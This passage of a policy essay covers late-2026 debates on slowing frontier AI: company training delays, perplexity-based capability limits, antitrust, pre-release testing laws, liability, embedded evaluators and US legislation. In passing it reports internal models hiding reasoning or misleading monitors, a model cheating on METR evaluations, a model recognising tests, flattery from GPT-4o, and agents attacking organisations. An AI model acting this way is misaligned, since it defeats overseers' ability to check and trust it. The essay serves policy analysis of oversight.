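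The evidence for a publicity stunt is mixed. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed in October. A false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits, so even the blog's author believes there was some delay. The essay also came too late to raise the offering price. It could still have helped the shares afterwards, but a stock index added Anthropic on the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

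The objection that the companies kept selling is stronger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI launched Astra 16 days after announcing its summer pause. Most of the delays affected training, which was still months from bringing commercial benefits. Those delays still have some value, because some of the dangers arise during training, but Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence that a developer will give up sales it could make now.

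The summer pauses are also weak evidence of how a company would respond to a warning alone, because agents had already attacked other organisations and carrying on unchanged could have led to another attack and legal trouble. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

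On 24 November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources, including staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays their claims that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety.

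OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is right and limits what a company achieves by delaying only the public release. The staff spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't judge how many colleagues agree with them. Their fear is also about a future choice, and the delays so far can't show how that choice will be made.

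### The July letter and Amodei's September essay

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

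The signatories also referred to "intense competitive pressure", which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Because people from rival companies signed the statement, each company can see that many people at the others would prefer a joint limit, which is useful to know before negotiating one. The statement doesn't change what each company gains by hurrying.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology.

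Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI made the same promise. Embedded evaluators could address one complaint about the November delay, because they could see when a training run was due and when it started. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

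Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident about safety or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If not, the fear of losing to China is only part of Amodei's reason for continuing.

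### A limit based on perplexity

A joint limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki proposed basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross a common threshold until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He warned that, as early as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than monitoring improves. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should begin.

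To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and record the probability it gave each token before seeing it. Perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), where the p's are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

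Scores from different companies are hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might divide a passage into 100 tokens and have a perplexity of 8. A second model that divides it into 150 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability would have a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to use the same passages for every company and make sure that no model had seen them in training.

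Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from some techniques, including step-by-step reasoning. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack. A company could therefore keep its perplexity above the limit and still make its model much more capable. A company near the limit would have a reason to report a score worse than its model's true score. OpenAI has published figures on its own models' progress, but InfoCom notes that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

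Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea a company proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They recommend using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and say that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

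The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve. The staff accounts from November suggest why this test matters and why it would be difficult. A model that gives its monitors misleading explanations might appear easy to monitor.

Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a threshold without a number can't yet stop anyone. But the proposal commits OpenAI to the position that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and critics can now hold the company to that.

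### Checking and enforcing an agreement

None of these proposals includes a penalty for a company that crosses the limit. As in the two-firm example, a developer could gain more by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, unless the others could detect a breach quickly and penalize it heavily. The vaccine makers' pledge of 2020 had no penalty either, but the FDA controlled access to the market.

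Training runs are harder to monitor than public releases because they happen inside a company's own buildings. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power each developer was using and for what, while protecting its secrets from rivals. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (OpenAI). Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Amodei now wants Congress to write the rules into law, because he doesn't think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

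### Competition law

An agreement between companies to slow down could be illegal, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI was free to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company may decide for itself when to sell a product. But if it had agreed with Anthropic and Google that none of them would release a better model before a certain date, customers would have lost the choice that competition normally gives them.

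Safety is not a reliable defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their profession's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that rivals can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to delay pollution controls so that each could avoid the expense without fear that another would offer a cleaner car. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

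The antitrust risk depends largely on what the developers agree to do. Companies in many industries set technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Pachocki proposes both a shared way to calculate perplexity and a promise not to train models beyond a certain score. The shared calculation would probably be fairly safe, but the promise is riskier because it looks more like an agreement to limit what the industry produces.

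Companies can reduce the legal risk. US law generally protects firms that jointly ask the government for regulation, as the July signatories did. Developers could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. In 2020 the department cleared a proposal by six makers of COVID-19 antibody treatments to share information about manufacturing capacity. Congress could remove most of the doubt by setting the limit itself or by exempting an agreement from competition law. Anthropic seems aware of this risk, since it said in August that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing.

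### Chinese and open-weight developers

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies' models are in most cases no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A joint delay of six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead if Chinese companies kept working at the same speed. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the risk is manageable.

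Slower releases in the United States might also slow Chinese companies, if they depend partly on copying American models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. But a country that stole a model's weights would catch up at once. If a company uses a delay to protect its weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, the delay might therefore preserve more of a lead than it loses.

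Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had too. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company thought that one developer would achieve much less by pausing alone. The condition keeps a careful firm from falling behind its competitors, but it also lets any important developer block the pause by refusing to join.

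Open-weight models make a limit harder to maintain, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. In the summer Brockman warned that open-weight models with cybersecurity skills only months behind the best were already available. He expected the next one to make the threat significantly worse. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. A pause by the leading companies could still give defenders time to repair their software before open-weight models caught up, but it would have to keep the most capable models from attackers while letting defenders use them.

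## Laws that would require testing before AI release

A law could bind developers that refuse to join an agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress for such a law. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a firm that skips its tests gains more by reaching the market sooner than it adds to its own expected losses. Requiring government approval before sale would remove that gain, because the firm couldn't sell an untested product. Liability would add to the firm's expected losses. Audits, published test results and evaluators inside the firm would make a skipped test easier to discover, so that customers, rivals or officials could respond.

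### Approval before sale

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed regulating the most capable AI models much as the FDA regulates drugs and high-risk medical devices. At several points in a model's development and use, developers would have to show a regulator that it was safe enough. *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article in Observer, proposes letting developers build what they like in the laboratory but requiring a thorough evaluation before they make a model widely available.

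The bill in Congress that comes closest to requiring testing before release is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. According to Fortune (2026), it would require developers to submit their most advanced AI for testing by the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

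Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the public. Under a 2024 standard, they should test a model on at least 2,000 questions, many of them about forbidden content. Setting a pass mark for such a test is fairly easy because the harm is in the answers themselves.

An AI model that might help someone make a weapon is harder to evaluate than a drug. The closest match to a drug trial is an experiment in which half the participants, chosen at random, attempt a task with the model's help and the other half use only the internet. If 20 of 100 people wrote a workable laboratory plan with the model and 10 of 100 did so without it, the model would have doubled the success rate, but nobody has agreed how large an increase is too large. Writing a plan is also just a surrogate for making a weapon, and researchers can't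 run a confirmatory trial because it would be a real attack.

Models also change after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each had been tested for the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, the updates would have been delayed by 20 weeks in total. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI get a defined range of changes approved in advance. That works when a company can foresee what a change might do, but OpenAI didn't foresee that a score based on users' approval would help make GPT-4o flatter them.

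Unlike a drug, Claude Opus 4.6 could often recognise that it was being tested. Requiring approval before sale also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, calls drug approval "an expensive, slow, and centralized permission system" and points out that it manages uncertainty without removing it. Slow drug approval caused deaths, as the drug lag showed. Delaying an AI model by a month would usually do less harm, because people could still use the previous model and would miss only the improvement. The harm could be much greater if attackers already had a comparable model and defenders were still waiting for theirs.

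Another objection is that the science of testing is too immature for a law. METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated, so a legal limit on that measure would have been meaningless. But Congress required controlled trials of drug effectiveness in 1962, before the methods were settled, and the FDA published detailed rules on what made a trial adequate only in 1970. A first AI law could similarly require access, time and publication before it set any pass marks.

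Inconclusive tests are a harder problem. Weak tests could block almost every model if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, but they will block almost none if the regulator has to prove danger. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 after Apollo Research had declined to give a verdict, and a law would have to specify whether a company may do that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic used to ask mainly for openness. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. After Claude Mythos showed what AI could do to computer security, he concluded that binding rules were due.

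He modelled them on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline had no such limits.

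Letting a tested model go on sale unless the government objected would resemble the approval by default that Frances Kelsey faced with thalidomide. In aviation, another cautionary case, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and the agency certified it without fully understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

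In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release, and also when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; publication of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or an authorised third party, with power for officials to block release, training or internal use |
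| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts inside the company with access close to an employee's |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Power to block training or deployment above certain capability levels if safeguards don't match |

This goes well beyond the June proposal, because officials could act before a model went on sale. For instance, they could have stopped a company from continuing the kind of training that preceded the Hugging Face attack. For the last principle, a law could instead limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but Amodei prefers required safeguards, with thresholds set by an agency, according to UA.News.

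The Trump administration's main objection is China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A rule that covered only public release would do little to reduce the US lead, since a company could keep using its model in research. The wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it more. If all progress stopped during that time, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei estimates. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models.

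Amodei would protect the lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to the country and cutting off its remote access to data centres. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that he also wants a deal with China that would include tests before release and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. These two aims conflict. Observer reports that China already suspects the American calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it catching up.

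OpenAI has moved more slowly towards supporting government control. In June its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported mandatory evaluations but declined to back requiring companies to get government permission before releasing a model, according to what appears to be a Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel (2026). On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation, including common testing and independent assessment.

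Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists compulsory evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's requests. Lehane describes this evaluation as something OpenAI did itself before using Astra more widely inside the company. He wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but doesn't say an agency should approve each release. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence also leaves the government's role open.

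Critics suspect that the two leading companies are asking for rules to keep competitors out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting them form a "safety cartel", and the researcher Kristy Loke finds it suspicious that they want a slowdown just as cheap Chinese models are undercutting them. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate.

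Rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. A law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 4 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03 per cent from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Lehane says the requirements should cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, which would spare start-ups. That exemption wouldn't help a company just above the threshold, but the government could scale fees to revenue or pay for the tests itself.

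### Liability

Liability lets a firm decide how much to test and makes it pay for harm it causes. In the two-firm example, a firm gained from testing only if it would bear most of the loss from a failure.

Much depends on which losses the law assigns to the developer. Dean Ball, who now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", separates a developer's own conduct from misuse by its customers. He writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that xAI should pay if a model escaped from one of its internal tests and began to scam people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from claims over misuse by their customers.

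That would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would work only if the government was willing to shut lenient certifiers down. Amodei opposes such protection, arguing that a company should pay for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care even if it has obeyed every safety rule.

Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that governments have often limited liability for new technologies, including COVID-19 vaccines and rocket launches. But the vaccine makers still had to satisfy the FDA, while a US AI developer with the same protection would face no comparable check.

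Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a firm with assets of $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer has a reason to inspect what it covers. US nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps their liability in return. But no insurer could cover the largest losses that AI developers say they fear.

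Other harms are too scattered to trace. If a criminal consulted three companies' models before an attack, a court might be unable to tell which model's help had been decisive. The families suing OpenAI face a similar problem, since they have to show that ChatGPT contributed to deaths that may have had several causes. Compensation also comes late. Merck agreed to its main Vioxx settlement more than seven years after discussing a heart trial and deciding against it.

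*Be It Enacted*, a proposal Ball published in Hyperdimensional before joining OpenAI, argues that courts can already hold AI developers liable and that new laws should mostly require openness. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

### Audits and publication

The laws passed so far rely mainly on making developers assess their models and report what they find.

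| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Evaluate and red-team models that pose "systemic risk", reduce the risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar to California's, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
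| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | None in advance, but the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing | None | None |

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires both outside audits and the kind of reporting that California and New York require, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. It doesn't require developers to get the state's approval before release.

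The American fines are far smaller than the revenue a company could lose by waiting. By the earlier estimate, delaying a new model by a month might cost Anthropic up to $1.8 billion in revenue, while California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million. Only the European penalty is on a similar scale to the lost revenue, since three per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion.

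SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework first, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have replaced its promise to pause without penalty under this law. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its real policy, and he fears that companies could satisfy such laws with paperwork.

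Publication helps most where developers' promises depend on what rivals do. If these rules had applied in 2025, Google and xAI would have had to publish their reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 when they released the models. It is harder to get developers to report accidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

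### Evaluators inside the firm

An evaluator who works inside a company can find out what it left out of its reports. The public learned of GPT-4o's one-week safety tests from anonymous staff two months after the launch. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen the schedule beforehand. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to admit such evaluators, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks.

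On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but the accord has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company abandoning its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

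Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they review.

METR, which Anthropic gave access two weeks later, is more independent. Six of its researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories like these but can't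 veto publication, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This improves on METR's earlier agreements with OpenAI, which required OpenAI's approval of METR's reports.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

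These evaluators all work by invitation, and none can stop a release. They make it more likely that outsiders will learn of a hurried test, but this matters only if someone then acts on it. Amodei's principles would make access compulsory and give officials the power to act.

### Lobbying and the fight over state law

California came close to enacting a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly audits and a way to shut a model down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled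 out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which dropped the ban on risky releases, and Newsom signed it. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI originally opposed this law too but has since pushed to toughen it. The company now also supports the New York and Illinois laws and several newer California bills. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these before and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

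Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, doubts that companies' lobbying matches their public statements. Axios reports that in September he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane wrote the same week that OpenAI supports independent audits in Massachusetts.

The industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own funds, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. When Wiener and Bores ran for Congress, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry's funds would try to defeat them as a warning to other politicians. It also reported that Bores raised $1.2 million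 on his first day, and that much of the early enthusiasm came from people worried about AI safety. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* called the threat overstated, because there is little evidence that a similar fund for the cryptocurrency industry had swung elections.

Companies and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt' in NYT op-ed* reports Amodei's criticism of the proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from governors and lawmakers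 of both parties.

Overriding state laws would have left most developers with no safety law, because Congress had passed none of its own. Lawmakers have since offered the industry a single national rule if it accepts federal safety requirements.

### Congress in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal law required developers to test a model before releasing it. The main attempt to pass one began in June as a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the results of risk assessments before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states would lose the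 power to regulate how companies build AI.

The auditors would check whether a company had followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. But the fines would be far larger than California's, since a single violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million.

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Trahan was by November rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

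Some lawmakers want to go further than required testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

Bills that don't pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democratic control to improve the chances of regulation, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.
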